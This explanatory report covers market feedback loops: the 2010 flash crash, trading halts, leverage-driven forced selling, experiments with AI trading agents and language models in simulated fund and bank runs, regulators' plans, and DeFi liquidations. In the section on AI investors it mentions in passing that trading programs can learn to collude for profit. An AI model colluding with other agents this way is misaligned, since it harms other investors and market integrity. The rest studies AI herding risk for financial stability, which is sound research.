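1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g).

For the bank, the gain g is 0.2, so an initial rise of 10 points becomes 10 × 1.25 = 12.5 points. A gain of 0.9 would multiply the initial change by ten, and at a gain of 1 or above the process does not settle.

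In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) use the same formula to model markets with many AI traders. They put the gain between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. They estimate one input, the strength of the feedback from predictions to prices, from how long prices stay away from estimated fundamental values. They acknowledge that this does not isolate the effect of AI predictions. They also note that any model of amplification through feedback produces a multiplier of this form. A multiplier that fits the data is therefore weak evidence of which feedback is responsible.

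### The sale of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and rebounded within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. Much of the dispute about it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000. The E-mini trades on CME Group's electronic exchange, where computers match incoming orders with orders already waiting. The waiting orders to buy are the market's buy-side depth. A large sale uses up the highest-priced of these orders first, and the price falls unless new buyers arrive.

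The federal regulators of futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. Their staffs published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account of the day at length.

Worries about Europe had unsettled investors well before the crash. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The *Los Angeles Times* (2010) reported that officials had confirmed the company was Waddell & Reed. The sale was the largest one-day net change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

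The company used an execution algorithm, a program that divides a large order into small ones. It targeted sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". According to a comment quoted in *Benefits Canada*, a workplace benefits magazine, a seller might choose such a rule because traders generally regard higher volume as "a reasonable proxy for better liquidity", so they expect selling a small share of volume to have little effect on the price. The true objective was to sell without moving the price much, and volume was the proxy for how much the market could absorb.

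The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell large numbers of contracts, often within seconds, and hold few for long. Other buyers included investors who wanted to keep the contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares or funds, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

High-frequency traders soon began to sell what they had bought, often to one another. In fourteen seconds just before the market's low, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Each resale between them counted as volume, even though the buyer didn't intend to keep the contract. If traders pass 1,000 contracts among themselves ten times, volume rises by 10,000. A program that sells 9% of volume then sells 900 more before anyone has agreed to hold the first 1,000.

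By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in thirteen minutes. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the waiting buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program could have sold 1,050 contracts in about 24 seconds. Volume, the proxy for liquidity, had risen as liquidity fell. Over the whole 36-minute episode, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

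At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose by 6.4%. Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had returned to plausible levels.

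### A model of the volume loop

A toy model shows how a volume target can feed itself. Suppose other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells generates k contracts of trading in total, counting the original sale and all the resales. If the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, then

volume this minute = 10,000 + 0.09k × volume in the previous minute.

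The feedback gain is 0.09k. The table follows two invented values of k from the minute the program starts.

| Minute | Program's sales, k = 5 | Total volume, k = 5 | Program's sales, k = 12 | Total volume, k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 14,500 | 900 | 20,800 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 16,525 | 1,872 | 32,464 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 17,436 | 2,922 | 45,061 |
| 5 | 1,606 | 18,031 | 5,280 | 73,359 |
| 10 | 1,636 | 18,179 | 13,038 | 166,455 |

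At k = 5 the gain is 0.45, and volume settles at 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82 times its base. At k = 12 the gain is 1.08, and volume grows without limit as long as the program has contracts left to sell. This runaway growth begins when k is a little above 11. The program would take 47 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts at k = 5 and 11 minutes at k = 12. At a constant 900 contracts a minute, it would take 84 minutes.

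The algorithm's rule is the same in both cases, and 9% seems equally cautious. Whether the loop settles depends on k, which is determined by how other traders react. Testing the program in a market where traders kept what they bought would not reveal that the loop might not settle. However, the model describes only volume. The price falls if the program sells contracts faster than people willing to hold them will buy, and the rule took no account of those buyers.

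### The exchange's objection

CME Group (2010) defended the sale the day after the official report came out. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. In the last three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales. It also sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising.

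The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare the order with a volume that resales had inflated. The order is better compared with the number of contracts short-term traders were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined position of high-frequency traders rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, and that the largest position of the slower market makers was about half that. The program sold 35,000 contracts during the fall, roughly six times as many as the two groups together would normally hold.

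A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume falls below 5% of current volume only if volume grows by more than 80% a minute or the program misses its target. If the program was on target, its low share was a sign that trading was accelerating. But the loop could not have sustained such growth by itself unless k was at least 20, so other people's reactions must have mattered a great deal.

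The objection about the rising market is harder to answer, because the same program, following the same rule, sold about 40,000 contracts after the halt while the price recovered. Enough buyers had returned to absorb the sales, so a volume target does not make a crash inevitable, even with an order this large.

### High-frequency traders

Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders set off the crash. They used confidential records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it to identify sixteen high-frequency accounts and 179 market makers. Both groups traded heavily and held small positions, but the high-frequency accounts traded far more often.

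They then related each group's second-by-second changes in holdings to changes in price. On the three earlier days, the high-frequency group bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible step, than when it did not move, while the market makers bought about 14 fewer. The high-frequency traders were following price movements, and they tended to reverse these trades ten to twenty seconds later.

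On the day of the crash, they shed their holdings at the same rate as before, about 0.5% a second. Their response to a one-tick change was smaller, at about 11 contracts. While prices were falling, only one of the estimated relationships differed significantly from the rest of the day. Kirilenko and colleagues kept this finding in the version published in 2017. The fall lasted thirteen minutes, so the data are limited and don't prove that nothing changed, but they are good evidence against a sudden switch in strategy.

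Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. These traders' programs often took the last contracts available at the best price just before it moved, leaving slower traders with a worse price. In a calm market this only speeds up small price changes, but with many people selling at once, it deepened the fall. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) propose a kill switch for AI trading and cite the episode as a case of automated systems that worked as designed but together destabilised the market.

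The evidence on the traders' contribution is less direct. Kirilenko and colleagues could not estimate the cost that high-frequency traders imposed on market makers, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results appeared. They also doubt that other researchers will ever be able to check the work.

### Fragmented markets and false orders

CME Group blamed the crash on the way Americans trade shares. A share can trade on many venues at once, and in 2010 the venues had different rules for slowing trading down, so a pause on one could send sellers to others with fewer buyers. Slides by CFTC and SEC staff (2010) list two symptoms from that afternoon: the New York Stock Exchange reached more of its "liquidity replenishment points", at which it slowed automatic trading in a share, and exchanges declared "self help", which allowed them to stop sending orders to a venue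 that was responding too slowly.

Fragmentation helps to explain the strangest trades. Some shares sold for a penny because sell orders were matched with stub quotes, absurdly low bids that dealers posted without expecting to trade. Fragmentation explains the fall in the E-mini less well, since all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange. Both explanations may be right about different parts of the day.

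In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. Large false orders to sell make other traders expect prices to fall. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. In response to the charges, CME Group (2015) repeated that, according to its own analysis and the regulators', the futures market had not caused the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the staffs' report, whose account of the crash starts with the sale of E-minis.

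False orders could have discouraged buyers and helped thin the market. They could not have driven the volume loop directly, because cancelled orders add nothing to trading volume. The charges also covered trading on many other days, none of which ended in a comparable crash. Spoofing is therefore more plausible as one cause of the market's fragility than as a complete explanation of the crash.

### How much the volume target can explain

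The target best explains the speed of the sale. On another day in the previous twelve months, the same company had sold a large number of E-minis using both manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May. A program with a price limit would have stopped or slowed as the market fell, and one with a fixed schedule would not have sped up. The comparison is imperfect because the market on 6 May was already unusually nervous and busy.

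The target explains much less of the total selling. If the program alone had caused the eightfold rise in volume, the gain would have been 0.875, and each contract it sold would have generated nearly ten contracts of trading. But many others were selling too. Kirilenko and colleagues class traders as fundamental sellers if they ended the day with substantially fewer contracts than they began with. These traders often sold more than 5,000 contracts a minute during the fall and between 10,000 and 20,000 a minute around the low, while the program averaged about 2,600.

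Nobody knows how much of the fall in price the volume target caused, because the afternoon cannot be rerun with a different algorithm. The evidence is consistent with the target having worsened the fall by making a large but manageable order sell very quickly just as buyers were disappearing. It does not show that the market would have stayed calm without the target.

### Halts and price limits

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a rule to pause trading in an individual stock after a large price move, and the exchanges introduced these pauses from June 2010. CME Group asked for uniform price limits and short pauses across all the stock and futures markets, and for an end to stub quotes, which the SEC banned later that year. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace the pauses with a system called limit up-limit down. It prevents trades outside a band around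 a stock's recent average price, and pauses trading for at least five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds.

The five-second halt in 2010 more likely interrupted the feedback loop by giving buyers time to notice the low price and place orders than by lowering the volume that the program responded to. Five seconds without trading removes only about a twelfth of a minute's volume, so the halt hardly affected the 9% target. Kirilenko and colleagues favour this kind of pause, followed by an auction that collects orders and reopens the market at a single price. They prefer it to taxes or limits on high-frequency trading because they expect the traders to pass such costs on to others.

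The rebound began with the halt, which suggests but does not prove that the halt caused it. Low prices were already attracting buyers, and there is no similar crash without a halt for comparison. The halt also covered only the E-mini, and the worst trades in individual shares happened in the minutes around it.

When American shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, the new rules triggered more than 1,200 pauses in individual shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and traders use the prices of those shares to value the fund. The pauses protected individual securities but also removed prices that traders needed to value the funds reliably, and several funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

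A known limit can also change investors' behaviour before the market reaches it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets for fifteen minutes after a fall of 5% and closed them for the day after a fall of 7%. The rule closed the markets on its first day, and again three days later after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended it. A common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the limit could trap them, so falling prices led to more selling. If so, the rule raised the feedback gain it was meant to reduce, although share prices were also falling for other reasons.

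In March 2020, as Covid spread, falls of 7% in the S&P 500 halted all American share trading for fifteen minutes on four days. The markets reopened in an orderly way each time, but on some of those days they then fell further. A pause can help when the price has dropped because buyers are briefly absent, but it cannot reverse a fall that reflects bad news.

Trading halts are weakest where no single authority controls trading. In October 2016 the pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes, during the quiet early hours of the Asian day, and then recovered most of the loss. CME Group's safeguards paused trading in sterling futures, but trading continued directly between banks and other dealers, which is how most currency is traded. Some dealers used the futures price as a guide, so the pause may have led them to stop quoting prices just when quotes were needed.

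## Forced selling and shared models: risk limits that fail together

The fund company in the flash crash chose when to sell, but a firm that breaches a risk limit may have to sell at once, and its sales can push other firms over their own limits. These limits are based on the danger to one firm and don't account for what happens to prices when many firms sell to meet them on the same day.

### Leverage limits and value-at-risk

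Leverage is the ratio of a firm's assets to its equity, which is what the owners would have left after the firm repaid its debts. A fund with assets of 100 and debts of 90 has equity of 10 and leverage of 10. A lender, a regulator or the fund's own managers may limit leverage so that a moderate loss can't wipe out the equity and leave the fund unable to repay its lenders in full.

Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in a hundred. Firms usually estimate it from recent price movements. If daily returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, the one-in-a-hundred loss on a portfolio worth 100 is about 2.3. If the standard deviation doubles, so does the value-at-risk, and a fund with a limit of 2.3 has to halve its holdings even if it has lost nothing.

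A fund seeking the highest return has a reason to stay close to its limit, because unused borrowing capacity earns nothing. Calm markets encourage this, because a fall in measured volatility lets the fund hold more for the same value-at-risk.

### How one sale leads to the next

Suppose the fund with assets of 100 and equity of 10 has a leverage limit of 10, and prices fall by 1%. Its assets are now worth 99, it still owes 90, and its equity is 9. The limit now allows it to hold only 90 in assets, so it must sell 9 and use the money to repay debt. If the sale pushes the price down another 0.5%, the remaining assets lose 0.45 in value. Equity falls to 8.55 and the limit on assets to 85.5, so the fund must sell another 4.05. The table continues the calculation, assuming that each sale moves the price in proportion to its size.

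| Round | Price fall | Loss | Equity left | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 0.50% | 0.45 | 8.55 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 0.19 | 8.36 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.08 | 8.28 | 0.72 |

Each loss forces a sale nine times as large, because the fund must restore its ten-to-one ratio. The feedback gain starts at about 0.45 and shrinks a little as the holdings shrink. By the time the process settles, the fund has sold about 16 and the price has fallen by 1.9% instead of 1%.

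One fund would rarely move a market that much. Suppose that ten identical funds hold the same asset, and that the 0.5% fall comes from all ten selling 9 at once. A fund that sold alone would move the price by only 0.05%, and its second sale would be about 0.4 instead of 4.05. A manager who tests the limit on a single fund therefore finds almost no feedback. With twenty-three such funds, the second round of forced sales would be larger than the first.

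The price effect of a sale is an externality. When one of the ten funds sells, nine tenths of the resulting loss falls on the other nine, and the seller's risk measure omits that share. The seller also treats losses caused by the other funds' sales as random outside shocks.

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin called this danger "endogenous risk" in a 2003 essay. They compared it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in June 2000. A slight sideways movement made pedestrians adjust their steps to keep their balance, and because they all adjusted at the same moment, they pushed the bridge further. The chance of so many people falling into step by accident was negligible, but the bridge's movement coordinated them.

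A value-at-risk model assumes that traders' responses to risk don't affect prices. This is a reasonable approximation while traders buy and sell for different reasons, but it fails when a price fall gives many of them the same reason to sell. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2004 theoretical paper in which Danielsson and colleagues showed that prices become more volatile when every firm works under the same value-at-risk constraint.

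### August 2007 and other market evidence

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares suddenly suffered heavy losses. Many were market-neutral. They bought some shares and sold others short (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price), so their gains and losses from a movement of the whole market should have cancelled out.

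Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy similar to the funds' own, which buys the previous day's losers and sells its winners short. It lost about 1.2% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. At the eight-to-one leverage they assumed, a fund would have lost about a quarter of its capital in the first three days. A fund that cut its positions on Thursday would have missed most of the recovery.

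They argue that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps because it needed cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds' losses raised their leverage, so they cut their positions too. A fund's own risk model would have given little warning, because it contained the fund's positions and past prices but not the number of other funds with the same positions.

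The Friday rebound supports this account, since prices that fall because of bad news about companies seldom recover within days. But Khandani and Lo could not identify the first seller or observe anyone's leverage, and they presented the explanation as a hypothesis. Prices alone cannot show whether the later sellers had hit a limit or sold out of fear.

Kohli describes an older case, the crash of October 1987. Investors then managed $60–90 billion of shares by "portfolio insurance", which meant following formulas to sell as prices fell. A handful of institutions did a large part of the selling.

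The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that hedge funds amplified movements in British government bond yields when they reduced their leverage after war broke out in the Middle East. It also warned that a small number of heavily borrowed funds pursue similar trades in several countries' bond markets. The market absorbed the sales this time, partly because reforms had made other kinds of fund more resilient. None of these episodes depended on modern AI, so they show that joint selling happens but not whether AI will make it worse.

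### Programs that learn to run

In a run, investors withdraw because they expect others to, which forces selling even without a formal risk limit. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, replaces human investors with AI in a standard model of a run on a mutual fund.

The fund has fifty investors with one share each, and thirty of them can act. Each can redeem now and receive 1, or stay for a later payment that depends on θ, the strength of the fund's investments. To pay out 1 in a hurry, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the difference. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

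2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W).

When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if twenty others do and 0.79 if all twenty-nine do. Everyone gains if all stay, but nobody wants to be among the last few. Redeeming is the better choice when θ is below 0.5, whatever the others do, and staying is the better choice when it is above about 0.76. Between those values, the theory allows either outcome.

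The first group of AI investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps an estimate of the reward for each action at each level of θ. After every round, it replaces the estimate for the action it took with 90% of the old value plus 10% of the new reward. It sometimes tries a random action, but less often as training continues. Anand and colleagues trained the thirty programs for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times.

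In the basic game, the programs all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed invested when it was higher, which is the best response if the others are equally likely to redeem or stay. Anand and colleagues then added default risk, so that the investments paid in full with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing. The average payment did not change, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before. The Q-learning programs instead redeemed at nearly every level of θ, even where staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

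In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, Anand and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the "hot stove effect". The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on one again, even a cold one. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. With the learning rate they use, five defaults in a row reduce a program's estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1, and the program starts redeeming. It can discover its mistake only by staying again, which it now does only when it experiments. Its redemptions also lower the payment to programs that stay, which reduces their estimates too. Trading programs can also learn to collude for profit, but these programs settled on an outcome that made all of them poorer.

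The second group was made up of copies of DeepSeek's language model R1, each given the rules and asked for one decision. Default risk hardly affected their decisions, because they calculated the average payment. They also never redeemed when θ was high. In the middle range they split, although all had identical instructions. At θ = 0.55, some stayed because they expected the others to stay, while others assumed the worst or a 50–50 chance and redeemed. This made it hard to predict what would happen to the fund.

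Giving each investor its own noisy reading of θ made the language models more predictable. They all reasoned that the others would redeem below some threshold, and their redemptions closely matched the theory. In tests without default risk, the same noise made the Q-learning programs redeem more often than they had with exact information and more often than the theory predicts. Some still stayed invested, and Anand and colleagues conclude that even small differences in information can prevent full herding.

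The experiment shows that the method of learning can matter as much as the objective, since both groups had the same payoffs. It is weaker evidence of how often real programs would run, because the Q-learners started with no knowledge of the game, and a trading firm could give its programs more practice with rare defaults or a better way to learn from them. The language-model results come from one model, and the prompt gave it the game's payoff formula.

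Other language models did worse in a different test. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, placed seven leading models in simulated bank runs and in a debt-rollover game, where lenders decide whether to renew a borrower's loans. Although the agents were not instructed to cause trouble, 77% of the bank-run episodes and 83% of the debt episodes ended in failure. Each decision changed the conditions that the other agents faced, which may explain the contrast with the fund game, where there was only one decision. The percentages also depend on how fragile the simulated bank and borrower were initially, so they are not estimates of real failure rates.

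### Less imitation, more shared error

Language models may be less prone than people to one kind of herding, in which traders ignore their own information and follow the crowd. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), repeated a laboratory experiment that other economists had run with financial professionals. Traders act in turn, each seeing the price, the earlier trades and a private clue about what the asset is worth. The language models herded less than the professionals had, relying more on their own clues. Hansen and Lee could still induce them to follow the crowd by telling them to maximise profit in situations where doing so was profitable.

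The experiment measures imitation among traders who each have a separate clue. Investors who ask the same model about the same news may receive the same answer. They will then trade alike without copying anyone, so resisting the crowd does not protect against this.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in a simulated market, the price moved closer to the asset's true value as language models replaced simpler trading programs. This held for every family of models tested. But the part of the models' behaviour that did not correct the price was correlated across models, and more strongly among more capable ones. A market can therefore become more accurate on average while its traders' remaining errors become more correlated.

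Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a theory of why such errors do not average out. Both are economists in the Federal Reserve System, and Lee also worked on the herding experiment. They treat a shared model as an exposure common to all the agents built on it, which puts a floor under the system's risk however many agents there are. The arithmetic is simplest for forecasts. If N forecasts each have an error variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of

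ρ + (1 − ρ)/N.

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term, so a million forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are about as good as two independent ones. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. However, their parameters are illustrative, and they leave measuring real systems as an open problem.

Kohli, an independent researcher who simulated AI agents that manage portfolios for individual clients, estimates that the agents hold about as many independent views as 2.0 investors, and that even a very large number of equal providers would raise the figure only to 3.5. The estimates are low because one company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026 and different companies' models also agree with one another. They also depend partly on an assumption that 40% of the variation in views comes from clients' personal circumstances.

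A correlation measured in calm markets could also understate the risk in a crisis. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, divide a trading program into a layer that turns market data into features and a layer that turns features into a forecast. Two programs with the same first layer can produce different forecasts on ordinary days because their second layers differ. But their shared features capture and omit the same signals, so in a crisis their forecasts may suddenly converge.

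Qiu and Han propose a test that would expose two groups of programs to the same large shocks. Forecasts would vary equally within each group in calm conditions, but only one group would share a way of reading the data. They also expect similar programs to produce smooth price trends, which lower measured volatility and encourage everyone to build larger positions before the shock. They give a model and a design but no simulation results, so their claims remain hypotheses.

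### Shared opinions and shared rules

If shared models lead to joint selling, a market with one dominant model provider should have deeper falls than one with many. Kohli tested this in a simulation and found no such effect.

The simulated market contains twenty large American shares, with returns resampled from 1990 to 2022. AI agents manage 5% of it in the main case. Each agent forms views on the shares when its client talks to it, and checks its risk every day. Half the agents follow a volatility target, which cuts holdings as measured volatility rises, much as a value-at-risk limit does. About 30% halve a client's holdings after a loss of 15% from their peak. The outcome measure is the fall that the agents cause in the whole market over five days, at the threshold of the worst 1% of cases.

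That fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Annual volatility barely changed, from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15%, so a regulator who watched only average volatility would miss the danger. The agents also caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser, which had identical views but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates, though the margin of error on that comparison is wide.

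The number of model providers made little difference in the simulation because the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells another's, so even if every agent agrees, the purchases and sales largely cancel out across the market. A market-wide fall requires everyone to reduce risk at once, and the risk rules made the agents do so. Agents with independent opinions but the same volatility target will still sell together when volatility rises.

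This result seems to contradict what Qiu and Han expect, but their model has only one risky asset, so a shared negative opinion of that asset leads agents to sell the whole market. Which model is more realistic depends on what the agents' opinions are about. If they all decide that shares in general are too dangerous, offsetting purchases would not protect Kohli's market.

A fault at one provider also moves the market more when most agents use that provider. Kohli fed the agents false bad news for five days. The market fell by about 1.05% when the news reached only a provider used by 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. When the news reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% whether there were few providers or many.

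### What authorities are doing

Officials have moved from general warnings to experiments, but have not yet made rules for joint selling by AI agents. In an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank of England said it was running scenario analyses and simulations of AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that in June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the US SEC's chair thirteen questions about correlated trading and herding by AI agents.

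Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in Sintra on 30 June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this "could change quickly" (*Agents of change*, Breeden, 2026). If agents respond alike to the same triggers, they could amplify volatility in a crisis. The Bank is therefore working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

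Breeden also raised two possible safeguards as questions for the research to explore. Designers could include public policy objectives in the agents' goals, which would put part of the missing effect into the metric. Authorities could have something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She did not say who would operate the switch or what would trigger it.

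Seers, reporting for Reuters in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, read the speech as a possible shift, because officials had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Seers adds that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, had called earlier that month for tighter safeguards on AI agents. In its July report, the Bank gives more prominence to other dangers. The summary names cyber-attacks and operational failures as the risks that recent advances in AI have increased, and the report's warning about similar trades concerns hedge funds.

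### Which kinds of diversity reduce joint selling

Kohli compared several remedies using the same simulated clients and price histories. Negative numbers mean smaller market falls caused by the agents, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | Effect on the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) |
| Advice that depends more on the individual client | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
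| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A cap on agents' trading after it passes a trigger | −35% (±4) |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| Spread trades, a cap and different settings together | −63% (±4) |

Diversity of opinion did not help the market as a whole, and random noise made matters worse because the agents traded far more. Kohli recommends diverse models and personal advice to reduce crowding in individual shares. The results support personal advice more strongly, since among agents with strong opinions it reduced crowded switches between shares by 15%, while having more providers reduced them by only 5%.

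Diversity in the risk rules helped, but the best form depended on the rule. When every agent used a volatility target, giving them different settings reduced the fall by 65%, while slower trading reduced it by 19%. All the agents see the same rise in volatility however slowly they trade, so it helps if they respond to it at different levels. When every agent used the loss rule, slower trading reduced the fall by 34%, and different settings had no clear effect. Clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reach a 15% loss at different times, and the damage comes from the size of each sudden cut.

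The combined remedy reduced the fall by 59% to 70% under fourteen alternative assumptions, so the result does not depend on one parameter, though it does depend on the structure of the simulation. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the simulation represents other investors only with a formula for how far prices move. Nobody in the simulation buys because shares have become cheap or sells early because the agents are about to sell.

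Kohli reports no measurable cost to clients, but the estimates of that cost are imprecise. The effect on clients of varying the settings alone was −0.02% a year, with a margin of 0.28% either way. The simulation also fixes the settings in advance. In a real market, a firm that knows others will sell after a loss of 15% has a reason to sell at 14%, and if every firm reasons this way, their settings converge again. Someone would probably have to require firms to use different settings, because the benefit goes mostly to other firms' clients.

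Unused room below the limit is another defence. If the fund in the earlier example held 80 instead of 100 against equity of 10, prices could fall by almost 2.8% before it had to sell anything. This also protects the other funds, but the fund gives up the return on 20 of assets. A manager judged on return therefore has little reason to keep the room. A regulator can require it, provided that firms may use it in a crisis. If a firm may never use the buffer, the requirement only lowers the limit, and the firm still has to sell when it reaches the lower one. The Bank of England's July report proposes to make more of banks' capital buffers releasable under stress.

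The case for a market-wide kill switch is weaker when risk limits cause the selling. After the first 1% fall, the fund has leverage of 11, and stopping trade for an hour doesn't change that. When trading resumes, it must still sell 9 unless buyers have arrived or its lender has relaxed the limit. A switch aimed at AI agents would also stop any that would have bought. A kill switch fits Breeden's case of a faulty model better, since a pause gives people time to correct or disconnect the model before it trades again.

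Kohli's trading cap is a milder version of the same idea. The tightest cap cut the fall by 59%, almost as much as the combined remedy, but relying on it meant restricting trading on 54% of days. With slower trades and varied risk rules already in place, a looser cap restricted trading on only 0.7% of days.

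## Liquidation and transaction ordering in blockchain protocols

A fund usually keeps its risk limit private. Blockchain lending programs apply a similar limit that anyone can read in advance, so outsiders can write software to profit from it.

A blockchain is a public record of transactions. Many computers maintain it and add new transactions in batches called blocks. Ethereum, whose currency is ether (ETH), also runs programs that hold money and follow fixed rules. A lending program can't sue a borrower, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. It gets the collateral's market price from a price feed, or oracle, and checks the value of each borrower's collateral against the debt. This check omits two effects that occur when many borrowers fail it at once: sales of their collateral push its price down, and the rush to trade raises the fee for using the network.

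### A liquidation step by step

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, give an example of how such a program enforces its limit:

1. A user deposits 3 ETH at $3,500 each, worth $10,500. The program lends up to 80% of the collateral's value, and the user borrows the full $8,400.
2. ETH falls to $3,300. The limit is now $7,920, so the program opens the loan to liquidation.
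3. A liquidator, usually a bot, repays half the debt, $4,200. In return it may take ETH at the discounted price of $3,000, so it receives 1.4 ETH.
4. The liquidator sells the 1.4 ETH for $4,620 and gains $420 before fees.

The borrower still has 1.6 ETH of collateral and owes $4,200, just inside the new limit of $4,224. If the price falls another 0.6%, the loan fails the check again. If a thousand people had this loan, liquidators would sell 1,400 ETH. If those sales lowered the price by 0.6%, all thousand loans could be liquidated again. This is the same loop as in the leveraged funds' forced sales, except that any outsider with a bot can trigger the sale.

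A sudden price fall is worse because, below $3,080, the liquidator's discount means that each liquidation removes proportionally more collateral than debt. This leaves the rest of the loan with less collateral per dollar of debt.

On Compound, a large lending program, liquidators acted within the first possible block in about 26% of cases in 2019 and 70% in 2020, according to *Liquidations* (2020). Faster liquidation protects lenders, but it also makes the sales happen closer together.

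Liquidators can also get round the rule that limits them to repaying half the debt. In the example, a liquidator could first repay just under $4,000, which leaves the loan barely in breach, and then repay half of the remaining $4,400. The liquidator would repay almost $6,200 in total and gain nearly $620 instead of $420, at the borrower's expense. Qin and colleagues replayed one real liquidation with this strategy and found that it would have earned about $54,000 (1.36%) more.

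### MakerDAO's failed auctions

MakerDAO lends Dai, a token designed to be worth one dollar. In early 2020 it sold the collateral of failed loans by auction instead of at a fixed discount. Bidders first competed to repay more of the debt in exchange for all the collateral. Once a bid covered the whole debt, they competed to accept less collateral, and the borrower got back the rest. A fair price depended on competition, but Qin and colleagues found an average of only 1.99 bidders per auction over two years.

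On 12 March 2020, during the Covid market panic, ETH lost more than 40% of its value. *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) counts almost 4,000 auctions that day, worth about $10.4 million in total. Ethereum gave space in its blocks to whoever offered the highest fees, and fees rose so high that many bidders could not get their bids recorded. The few who remained won collateral with bids of zero, and the borrowers who had posted that collateral got nothing back.

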